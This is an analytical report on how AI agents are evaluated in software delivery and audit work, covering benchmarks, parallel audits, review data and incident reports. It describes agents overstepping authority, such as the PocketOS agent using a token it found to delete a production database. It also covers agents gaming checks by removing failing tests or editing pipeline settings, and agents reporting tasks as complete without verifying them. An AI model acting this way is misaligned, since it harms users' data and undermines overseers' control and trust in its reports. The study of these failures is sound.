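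In a small case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that debated by criticising each other's answers suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents working in sequence reached a confident answer because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

For the yearly billing plan, these results favour having one agent write the change, since each edit depends on the last, and something else check it. A swarm is better suited to reading 10,000 separate contracts.

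### Keeping to authorised scope

An agent can fix a fault and still exceed its authority. Tian and colleagues' benchmark is one of the few that measure this. A layer between the agent and the system enforces a policy on what the agent may change and records attempts at forbidden actions, such as deleting the whole test environment or reading protected secrets. The benchmark also counts repairs to services that the incident did not affect, and reports the fraction of an agent's actions that were out of scope or forbidden.

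Counting attempts is sensible, because a company's own system might not block the same action. But the main score reflects them crudely, since one forbidden attempt halves the score for the run and further attempts don't lower it any more. An agent could try to delete everything and still get a respectable score, so a company choosing an agent should look at the attempts themselves.

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond its authorised scope in simulated tests.

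There is less evidence about delivery pipelines. Barnes and colleagues found no standard test environment that includes approval gates, policy limits, changes to the pipeline's own settings, and people overriding the agent. SWE-bench measures whether an agent can write a patch, but not whether it would remove a test that was blocking the patch's release. Barnes and colleagues propose that future benchmarks report how often agents break their limits, how often people intervene, and how often a repair causes a new fault.

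### The limits of simulation

These tests are far too small to measure rare failures. Even if an agent solved all 90 SREGym problems, and those problems were a random sample of the faults it would face, its true failure rate could still be about 3%.

The tests are also short. A ninety-minute test can show an agent confusing one incident with another, but not what happens after six months, when the agent's notes have become long and out of date or the vendor has replaced the model. A test environment contains only the permissions its designers chose to include, whereas an agent's account in a real company may reach systems that people forgot about when they set it up. Deadlines are also hard to simulate. Tian and colleagues put the agent under time pressure, but their test includes no manager who is losing sales and tempted to approve a repair without reading it.

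Researchers can responsibly test destructive actions only in a simulation. No company would risk its only customer database to find out whether an agent deletes it. In a simulation, researchers can also repeat the same faults with a different agent, and they know what caused each fault, whereas people may still dispute the cause of a real incident.

This reply is a convincing defence of simulation. If an agent tries to delete a simulated database, the company learns something important without harming its customers, and can withhold the permission. But the company learns much less if the agent never tries, because the real system may put the agent in a situation that the test's designers did not think of.

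## Benchmarks and parallel audits in accounting

An accounting benchmark needs an expert's answer to compare with the agent's, even though books have to balance. Books can balance and still be wrong, as the yearly plan's revenue error shows.

### Closing the books

At the end of each month, a company's accountants close the books. They match the ledger to bank statements and other records, add costs that suppliers have not billed yet, correct mistakes and produce the month's figures. In 2025 Penrose Labs, a New York research team, tested AI models on this work with AccountingBench, which used a year of data from a real business. Public Accountant reported in *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* that the popular models of the time failed the test. According to *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), the data came from a single software company,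 and the models' work was judged against a human accountant's.

Following a company for a year is useful because each month starts from the previous month's balances. Suppose an agent records a £500 supplier payment twice in October. In November the ledger shows £500 less cash than the bank does. The agent can find the duplicate or invent a £500 receipt to make the two agree. The invented receipt would pass a check on the totals but leave two errors in the books, so graders have to examine the entries as well.

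An agent's totals may not agree with its own entries. On another benchmark, FinBalance, leading models reported balance sheets that differed significantly from those rebuilt from the models' entries, according to PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation*.

Benchek and colleagues' own benchmark is larger but covers only one month-end at a time. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies. The agent receives a short request, such as reconciling an account, and has to find the relevant files, which average 7.5 per task. A language model grades each answer against about 14 yes-or-no criteria. Its grades matched those of human experts on 97.1% of the criteria the experts checked.

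The best of nine models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. At least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of the tasks, according to *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, by Mercor, the company behind the test. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right on all eight attempts. For 58% of the tasks, no model produced an entirely correct answer on any attempt.

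These scores are a poor estimate of how often agents would fail at ordinary month-end work, because Benchek and colleagues selected material on which three earlier models had done badly. They also left out tasks that required the agent to ask someone a question. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with $50, so a company that tests an agent on a large budget and then reduces it may get much worse results.

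In 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, faulty reasoning was the main cause of the low score 59% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. The agents usually found the right documents but misapplied them. For example, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money.

In one published example, a law firm recorded $23,500 in fees as an expense when it should have recorded them as an asset. The agent compared the asset account with its supporting schedule, found that both showed zero, and reported that the ledger needed no change. The two matched because the fees were missing from both. An auditor's agent could make the same mistake at the maintenance company, where the invoices match the recorded revenue.

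Benchek and colleagues also found models from different vendors making the same mistake. On one task, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a new lease as the total for the whole business. This is only one example, but an auditor who used one model to check the other would miss this kind of common-cause error.

### Checking published accounts

Companies listed in the US file their accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each figure so that programs can read it. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,102 test cases built from 218 real filings. The model is given three types of task: looking for items with the wrong label, classifying a faulty relationship between two items, and finding a reported figure and calculating what it should have been. In the third type, for example, a summary might report $100 million of cash when the detailed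 figures add up to $95 million.

GPT-4o classified 91.8% of the faulty relationships correctly, the best result of 13 models. But no model found even one of the mislabelled items in more than 12.4% of cases, and the best score on the calculations was 13.9%. Most models failed the calculations because of arithmetic errors rather than trouble finding the figures.

The models are old, and the test limited each answer to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which may explain why two models that write out their reasoning scored zero on two of the three tasks. Automatic checking rules had already found every error in the set, so a company has little reason to use a language model for this job. *FinAuditing* is more useful as evidence of how well the models of 2025 could follow the structure of a set of accounts. *Herculean* (2026) makes the task more realistic by giving agents tools and requiring them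 to assemble the evidence from raw filings.

Wang and colleagues' cases all contain errors, so they cannot show how often a model would object to correct accounts. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tests models on both correct and erroneous accounts. It uses the accounts of 43 large American companies, along with altered versions in which one figure is changed by between 0.5% and 20%. In the main comparison, 14 models judged the 43 originals and 62 altered sets of accounts.

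Nine of the models flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts as wrong. Seven of those flagged every account, so they caught every error but were useless for telling correct accounts from incorrect ones. GPT-4.1 raised 41 false alarms, and in 39 of them it had found a real difference that was not an error. For example, it added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged a mismatch with the $35.0 billion of current assets that the company reported. The abbreviated accounts that Panda supplied had left out the other current assets.

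The prompt contributed to the false alarms because it included an instruction to check sums of this kind. Panda used the same prompt for every model, and a better one might have produced fewer false alarms.

Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes in the main comparison. However, many of the altered figures had decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions, which made them easy to spot. When Panda rounded these figures, the model caught 79% of the errors and still raised no false alarms. Because the test had only 43 correct accounts, the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

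Auditors also have to explain the errors they find. *AuditBench*, a 2025 benchmark that combines real financial tables with invented transactions, requires models to name the accounting standard that an error breaches. Panda's review of earlier research reports that models could identify errors in accounts but struggled to explain them or cite the standards.

Fraud is harder still to detect, because somebody has tried to make the accounts look right. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses real filings and the SEC's enforcement releases, and found that models struggled to connect the figures with management's account of them. Its fraud cases are all ones that the regulator eventually discovered, and a model may remember the famous ones from its training. The paper also acknowledges that its tasks do not capture how auditors request more evidence and revise their judgements.

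### Completing an auditor's workpapers

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the work of a junior auditor. It uses six fictional manufacturing and staffing companies, with an average of 179 files each, and bases some of the figures on statistics from real audits. In 45 tasks, the agent completes a workpaper, a spreadsheet in which auditors record their procedures, evidence and conclusions. The template specifies the procedures. To pass, the workpaper must satisfy all of about ten checks, which licensed accountants revised.

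Claude Opus 5.5, the best of eleven models, satisfied 95.8% of the checks, but only 69.2% of its workpapers passed. That gap is about what one would expect, since ten independent checks that each succeed 95.8% of the time would all succeed about 65% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's workpapers passed 43.6% of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 44.4% of the tasks on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 69.2% chance of passing, we would expect it to pass only 5% of the tasks on all eight. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, and an audit firm could not make the agent reliable on those tasks just by running it again.

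Auditors who examined the completed workpapers found four recurring mistakes. Agents added a figure to a table without considering its effect on the total. They looked only at the most obvious document and concluded that information was missing, for example when a short shipping schedule lacked details that were in the full shipping log. They traced amounts owed by customers to the client's own report of cash received, not to a bank statement. When a procedure required transactions from after the year-end, which the files did not contain, they tested current-year transactions instead of reporting that they could not do the work.

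The most serious mistakes seem to be relying on the client's own report and filling in a procedure without its evidence, because the finished workpaper doesn't show that evidence is missing. A reviewer can at least catch a wrong total by recalculating it.

Huang and colleagues also gave ten models 45 completed workpapers to review and correct. Claude Opus 5.5 improved the most, raising the share that passed from 28.9% to 62.2%. The other 17 workpapers still failed, and some got worse after review.

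Agents' median times ranged from 7 to 12 minutes, depending on the type of workpaper, while auditors estimated that the same tasks would take them 2 to 12 hours. These estimates exclude the time senior staff spend on review and corrections. Review may take longer for agents' work, because the agents wrote in sentence fragments and described at length how they reached an answer without making clear what the evidence indicated.

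The fictional files are tidier than most clients' records. The checks cover only part of each workpaper, so a workpaper that passed could still contain other errors. The company Modus Audit supported the study and employed most of the researchers. The results are still the best public evidence of how current models perform on routine audit work, but they do not show how often an agent would miss a material misstatement.

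### KPMG's parallel run

A parallel run can test agents on a real client's records without exposing investors to the agents' mistakes. In 2026 a KPMG team spent four months building more than 100 agents to audit a company, which KPMG did not name, in the FTSE 250, the group of London-listed companies just below the largest 100. The trial, code-named Project Exponential, was the first use of AI across all phases of a large UK audit, according to The Irish Times.

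Two partners and a director worked with senior managers and junior staff to build and run the agents. Staff set the objectives and supplied information about the company's business and previous audits. Agents on different parts of the audit then worked with each other and suggested next steps. An audit partner signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on it when formally signing off the company's accounts.

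Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said that in several cases the AI "was able to go so much deeper" than the regular team, and that it sometimes asked "better questions". She described only one intervention, which involved the agent that failed to match regulations to documents.

This single intervention does not show that the agents made only one error, because staff reviewed their work periodically and KPMG has not disclosed how many conclusions the staff changed. The praise is also hard to interpret, because Burnet knew which questions had come from the agents and her firm hopes to sell AI-based audits. The agents plausibly found questions that a human team had no time to look for, but a good question does not necessarily uncover a misstatement.

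KPMG plans to extend the project to up to 20 larger audits. Burnet said that the technology was not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits and few companies had "clean" enough data for agents. If KPMG chose its first company partly for its clean records, the agents may do worse at other companies.

According to Burnet, the system records the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters, with timestamps. An outside evaluator could use these records to trace where a mistake began. But KPMG gave the FRC only a high-level overview of the experiment and had not answered a request for further details when ITPro published *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*.

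PwC, another of the four largest accounting firms, has run several "parallel audit" projects. Andy Hammond, who leads its assurance work globally, told the press that the projects were meant to test AI extensively without relying on it. The published account includes no results.

The two firms have not reported any error rates, planted misstatements, blind grading or outside assessment. The lack of planted misstatements is the most serious gap. If a company's accounts are correct, a good team should find nothing material, but an agent that had read none of the documents would also find nothing. If the accounts contain an error that both teams miss, the two audits agree and the trial looks like a success. Twenty more audits would not help much, because even if one in ten sets of accounts contained a material misstatement, only about two of the 20 audits would involve one.

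### A trial with planted misstatements

A more convincing trial would use copies of records from past audits, with the companies' permission, so that nobody has to tamper with live accounts. An outside evaluator, such as a university, would plant misstatements in some of the copies and leave the rest unchanged. The errors should differ in size and kind. They might include a duplicated payment, an unrecorded debt, a forged invoice, and a misreading of contract terms that affects thousands of customers, like the one in the yearly plan. The evaluator could take some errors from enforcement cases and corrected accounts, to avoid planting only errors that are easy to imagine.

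An evaluator who plants an error must also change every document that the error would have affected. Otherwise a team might detect an inconsistency that a real error would not leave, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the decimals in Panda's test. Auditors also question the client's staff and write to its bank and customers, so the evaluator would have to prepare replies from all of them. The evaluator should also change companies' names, because a model may have been trained on their published accounts.

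Each copy would go to an ordinary human team and, separately, to agents with the staff who would normally supervise them. A third group could consist of agents working alone, to show how much the supervisors contributed. Every team would get the same evidence, including the same files from earlier years, and none would know how many copies contained errors. The human teams are essential because they miss things too. If agents missed 10% of the planted misstatements, a firm would need to know what share its own staff would have missed to judge whether that was acceptable.

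The graders should not know which team produced which findings. An editor would need to put the findings into a common format first, since sentence fragments could reveal which ones came from the agents.

The graders would then count the planted misstatements that each team missed and the correct items that it wrongly challenged. Both counts are necessary, because a team that challenged everything would miss nothing. Flagging the right account for the wrong reason should not count as finding the error. If a team reports an error that the evaluator did not plant, an independent accountant should investigate before anyone calls it a false alarm, because the original audit may have missed a real error. The agents should attempt each copy several times, since one good result could be luck.

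Such a trial would have to be large. If human teams find 80% of the misstatements and agents find 90%, the evaluator would need about 200 planted misstatements per kind of team for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Planting several in each copy would reduce the number of audits, but a team that misunderstands a company may miss several errors for the same reason, so they would not count as independent results. Complete audits at this scale would be extremely expensive, so it would make sense to begin with a single area, such as revenue.

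### Testing every item

KPMG expects agents to make audits "more comprehensive and targeted", partly by doing routine work so that auditors can spend more time on high-risk areas. Testing every item instead of a sample is also an advantage when errors are rare. If 10 of a company's 10,000 contracts are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of including any of them. An agent that reads all 10,000 and catches 90% of the errors would find nine on average.

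The agent would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly challenges 1% of the correct contracts, auditors have to investigate about 109 contracts to find the nine that are wrong, which is manageable. At 21%, the second-lowest rate among the models in Panda's test on a different task, they have to investigate about 2,100.

The FRC raises a more fundamental objection, cautioning that the evidence about each item may be less conclusive. In Huang and colleagues' test, some agents checked what customers owed against the client's own report of cash received. An agent that did this for 10,000 payments would establish only that two of the client's records agree, and a manager who invented a sale could easily have entered it in both. Checking 60 payments against bank statements would provide better evidence that customers had paid.

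The case for testing every payment is much stronger if the agent can obtain the bank's records directly, because it could then compare all 10,000 payments with evidence the client did not produce.

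## Field data and surveys of agents in use

When agents do work that customers or investors rely on, nobody has the right answers in advance, so researchers have to infer quality from records of, for example, how often developers undo a change. Researchers have done many more field studies and surveys of agents in software than in audit, partly because coding platforms log every change and review.

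### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

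That figure includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, adjusting for the general trend using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

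AI probably raised output, but the company was an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new repositories. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12% and not statistically significant, so a company with an old invoicing program should not expect its output to double.

Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests. The company produced 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

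| Share of pull requests with | Before the change | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company mainly had AI tools review the extra changes, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically. If the share of pull requests without a human review rose from 11% in early 2025 to 32% at the end, the number of such pull requests rose about ninefold, because the total also tripled. The study did not measure how many errors the automated reviewers caught, so it cannot establish whether they adequately replaced human reviewers.

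When people did review AI-authored changes, they seem to have taken them seriously. These changes received about 9% more comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for the size of the change, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge.

### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly, and the share merged drifted down from 91% to 85%. The revert rate is a better measure of quality than the merge rate, because lenient reviewers merge bad changes too. If less careful review had let through many obviously broken changes, developers would have had to undo them, so a sudden collapse in quality would probably have raised the revert rate.

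But developers only revert a change if somebody notices the fault. The yearly plan's revenue error, for example, might never have led to a revert. The revert rate also counts a misplaced button the same as a lost payment. If serious faults rose tenfold, from one change in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the revert rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even if developers reverted every one.

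Customers are affected by the number of failures, which can also grow while the failure rate stays flat. If developers revert 1% of changes, a company that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,100 will have 31 reverts a month instead of 10. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, so the revert rate fell even though there were more reverts.

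Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, a larger increase than for pull requests in general. Some of these fixes may have been for old bugs that nobody previously had time for, and others for bugs that AI had just introduced. The researchers could not separate the two because they had no data from the company's issue tracker. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer who made it was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison misses fixes by other people and faults that take longer to appear.

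AI-authored pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier work. This figure does not measure how often developers had to undo the AI's work.

### Review in open-source projects

One company is not enough to generalise from, but open-source projects also show signs of thin review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no detectable use of AI. This suggests reviewers were paying less attention, although comments per line would also fall if the new code contained more routine lines.

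In the same data, the share of changes formally reviewed by someone other than the author was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI changes. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so differences between contributors may matter more than whether a change used AI.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people and AI produced together received no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Some open-source projects have only one active maintainer, so the figure may not carry over to a company that requires a second reviewer.

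The evidence on merge speed seems contradictory. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents it studied merged faster on average than human ones, but AI-authored changes took longer at He and colleagues' company. One likely reason is that He and colleagues compared changes by the same author and adjusted for their size, while open-source contributors may give agents smaller tasks. Speed is a poor measure of quality because a change can merge quickly either when it is simple and correct or when nobody has read it.

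### From written code to released software

AI has increased software releases much less than it has increased coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting platform GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Together, code completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved sets of edits) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

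Their explanation is that people at the later stages hold up the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, suppose that a stage depends equally on the amount of incoming code, *c*, and on human effort, *h*, both set to 1 at the start. The equal weights are invented, but the exponents follow from the estimate:

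output = (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%.

The gap between commits and releases may mean that reviewers are doing their job by holding back bad code, or that good code is waiting in a queue. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The number of new apps rose to varying degrees in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them, and a larger share failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or customers may need time to discover them. The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, such as the maintenance company's invoicing program.

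Averages also hide large differences between teams. CircleCI (2026), which sells delivery pipelines, analysed nearly 28 million pipeline runs from September 2025 and reported that average throughput had grown by 59% in a year. The median team's throughput grew by 4%, while that of the top 5% of teams nearly doubled. CircleCI measures throughput as runs per day, so an agent's repeated attempts to repair a failing build also raise it.

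### Changes to the pipeline itself

Coding agents sometimes edit the pipeline's settings, part of what Barnes and colleagues call the control plane. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined how often five coding agents proposed such edits to popular open-source projects, using data up to October 2025.

Ghaleb concludes that agents rarely change these settings. Only 3.25% of the files they changed were in YAML, the format most pipelines use for their settings, and about a third of those belonged to a pipeline, which is about 1.1% of all changed files. But changing one file can be enough to turn off a test, and 2,383 of the 33,580 pull requests, or about 7%, changed a pipeline's settings. At that rate, a company that merges 100 agent pull requests a week would have to examine about seven changes to its own controls.

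Projects merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed the pipeline and 71.8% of the others. Automated builds and checks succeeded 75.6% of the time for pull requests with pipeline changes and 74.9% of the time for those without, a difference that is not statistically significant. Ghaleb infers from this that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code.

This inference is doubtful because the settings help determine what counts as success. An agent could make a failing build pass by repairing the code or by removing the failed test, and either would be counted as a success in these figures. The study is good evidence that agents can write settings that run, even though a small mistake can easily break a pipeline. Determining whether the changes were safe would require checking which tests and approvals each one added, weakened or removed.

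### Work that nobody checked

An agent may also hand back work that it has not checked. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) analysed 45 sessions of real work with GitHub Copilot's agent, all from the first author's workstation. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes, and the researchers estimate that 23.4% of these ended without any check after the last edit.

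An estimated 23.4% of the episodes were unverified (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Classification rules written for the study labelled 25.1% as unverified. The first author then inspected 30 episodes with each label and found that 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" ones were correct. Correcting for these errors gives 0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 = 23.4%.

In this study, "verified" means a check ran, not that it passed. The share of episodes that ended with a successful check could therefore be well below three-quarters. However, the logs leave out any testing the developer did by hand.

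The kind of check also matters, because running a program shows that it works at all but not that its results are right. In 40.3% of cases the agent just ran the changed program or a related one, and only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. The agent's own task list was even less reliable. It marked 322 tasks as complete after editing files, 57.8% of them without any check since the edits.

All the data come from one developer using one product, and that developer also helped write the classification rules and checked the results. The study is convincing evidence that agents sometimes finish without checking their work, but other companies cannot use it to estimate how often their own agents do so. The problem is not confined to this developer, since Khan and K S cite a separate analysis of benchmark runs in which 10.7% of successful runs had missing checks or related faults.

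Logs from 16 of the 45 sessions also contained what looked like passwords or access tokens. A company that keeps full agent logs for its auditor may therefore create a security risk.

### Bookkeeping and audit firms

Few comparable studies cover accounting, and the best known concerns bookkeeping. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, 2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Using AI was associated with closing the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and with 12% more detailed ledgers.

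Closing the accounts sooner is useful to a business, and detailed accounts are easier to analyse, but neither speed nor detail measures the error rate. The maintenance company could record its yearly contracts in a separate, clearly labelled account and still count the revenue too early. Closing sooner might mean that AI had removed tedious work, or that people spent less time checking. Researchers would need to compare the entries with the underlying contracts and bank records to tell which.

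Audit firms could collect better evidence because they know which tools each team used and what later reviews found. But in 2025 the FRC found that few of the six largest UK firms measured how AI affected audit quality. Without these measurements, a firm will struggle to notice if a certified tool performs worse on real clients' records. The finding predates the FRC's March 2026 guidance, and some firms may have improved since.

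Audit quality is hard to measure, since a clean opinion on correct accounts shows little about the work behind it, and a missed misstatement may take years to emerge. This is a reason to combine several imperfect measures, because a firm that measures nothing can rely only on its staff's impressions.

### Surveys of adoption and confidence

Agents are already common in large organisations. In a Bank of England and FCA survey of financial firms, published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 respondents who gave full responses had deployed agents. The survey had 196 respondents in total, and if none of the other 91 had deployed agents, the share would be 43%. According to Hsu and colleagues, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests from agents each week after human review. No error rate was published with this figure, but if reviewers missed a serious error in 1% of these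 pull requests, at least 13 would get through every week.

Google Cloud's DORA research programme on software delivery is unrelated to the EU law of the same name. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that the programme's 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals. According to TechTarget (2025), AI adoption had risen from 76% to 90% in a year, and more than 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive. One version of the programme's report, Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), gives 95% for adoption.

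According to Harvey's summary in *DORA 2025* (2025), the survey also linked AI to faster but often less stable delivery. Harvey told TechTarget that he was not surprised that speed improved before stability. His implied forecast that stability will follow is plausible, but a survey from mid-2025 cannot confirm it.

A later report from the programme, published in June 2026 on the return on investment from AI, warns that productivity may fall at first, partly because developers have to check much more code, and that testing and change approval can become bottlenecks. These warnings fit what happened to the reviewers at He and colleagues' company. The Japanese trade site @IT describes the report's findings in *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026).

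The DORA survey linked AI adoption to instability, whereas He and colleagues found no increase in the revert rate in the company's records. Both findings can hold if AI causes failures that developers repair without a revert. The difference may also come from timing, because the company's records run nine months past the survey and cover newer models. The survey also does not establish that AI caused the instability, since teams under pressure to release quickly may both adopt more AI and make more mistakes.

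Developers' reports of time saved have fallen while recorded output has risen. In surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed clearly less friction than before AI, and engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. People may be using the hours they save to make more changes, then losing some of that time to review. The second survey may also have reached different people, or developers may have forgotten how long the work used to take.

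People who oversee audits are more cautious. The Centre for Public Interest Audit found that 23% of audit committee chairs, who lead the board committee that oversees a company's audit, had limited confidence in AI. The other 77% may not have had good evidence for trusting it, and few chairs could get such evidence if audit firms do not collect it.

In software, too, confidence in AI is more common than full record-keeping. Perforce (2026), which sells development tools, surveyed 820 technology professionals, more than half of them senior executives. It found that 77% were confident in AI's output, but only 39% had full automated audit trails. If both figures apply to the whole sample, at least 38% were confident without such trails. They may be right about the quality of their software, but they could find it hard to prove to an auditor.

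## Incident reports

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. The founder and the company that hosted the database both published accounts detailed enough to follow the failure step by step.

### The PocketOS deletion

The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found its login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

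To do so, it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes.

The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete a volume that held the live database. Railway's system carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

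The backups seemed to disappear too. Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. The most recent other copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The deletion had also damaged records that an accountant would rely on, because some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database although the payment provider was still billing them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

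More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway later recovered all of the customer's data, according to its account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

### The founder's explanation and the provider's

Crane blames both vendors. Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands did not stop this one. Railway let a single request erase live data, stored backups beside that data, and issued tokens that he calls "effectively root", meaning they could do anything.

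Railway accepts part of this. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could undo them, but the older route that the agent used did not. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced the same delay for requests from programs. Abdelwahab also partly blames the agent, which nobody had asked to delete anything, and the choice of token.

The two accounts conflict on whether Railway tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some restricted to one environment of one project, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Crane seems wrong about environments, but the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists don't limit which operations they can perform where they work. If PocketOS needed to manage domains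 for its live service, a token restricted to production might still have allowed the agent to delete the production database.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane thought they were gone. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster copies. Railway is right that a copy survived, since the data came back, but nobody could confirm this for 30 hours, so the copy didn't help the rental businesses on Saturday morning.

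According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS was using the agent on live systems instead of keeping it in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging and the agent reached production through a token he did not know was dangerous. He was in a better position to know than TechSpot, but he had also contacted lawyers and had reason to blame his suppliers, just as Railway had reason to blame the token. Crane and Railway agree that the agent found the token on a PocketOS machine, made one request, and met no delay, so these are the safest parts of the story.

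### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as the agent "on the record".

A language model's answer to a question about why it acted is newly generated text, written to fit the conversation so far. Logs can confirm some of it, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before acting, but not that it "guessed". A differently worded question might have produced a different motive. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details that came from the chatbot.

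The confession is also doubtful because it misapplies a rule. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands to git, the program that tracks versions of code, but a request to Railway to delete a volume is not a git command. The rule's intention was clear enough, but its wording left a gap that an investigator would want to know about, and the confession obscures that gap.

In July 2025, a coding tool from Replit wiped a software company's database and then produced an apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). An agent could produce the same apology whether the main fault lay in the model, its permissions or a misleading instruction, so the apology does not help identify the cause.

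### The outage that Amazon disputes

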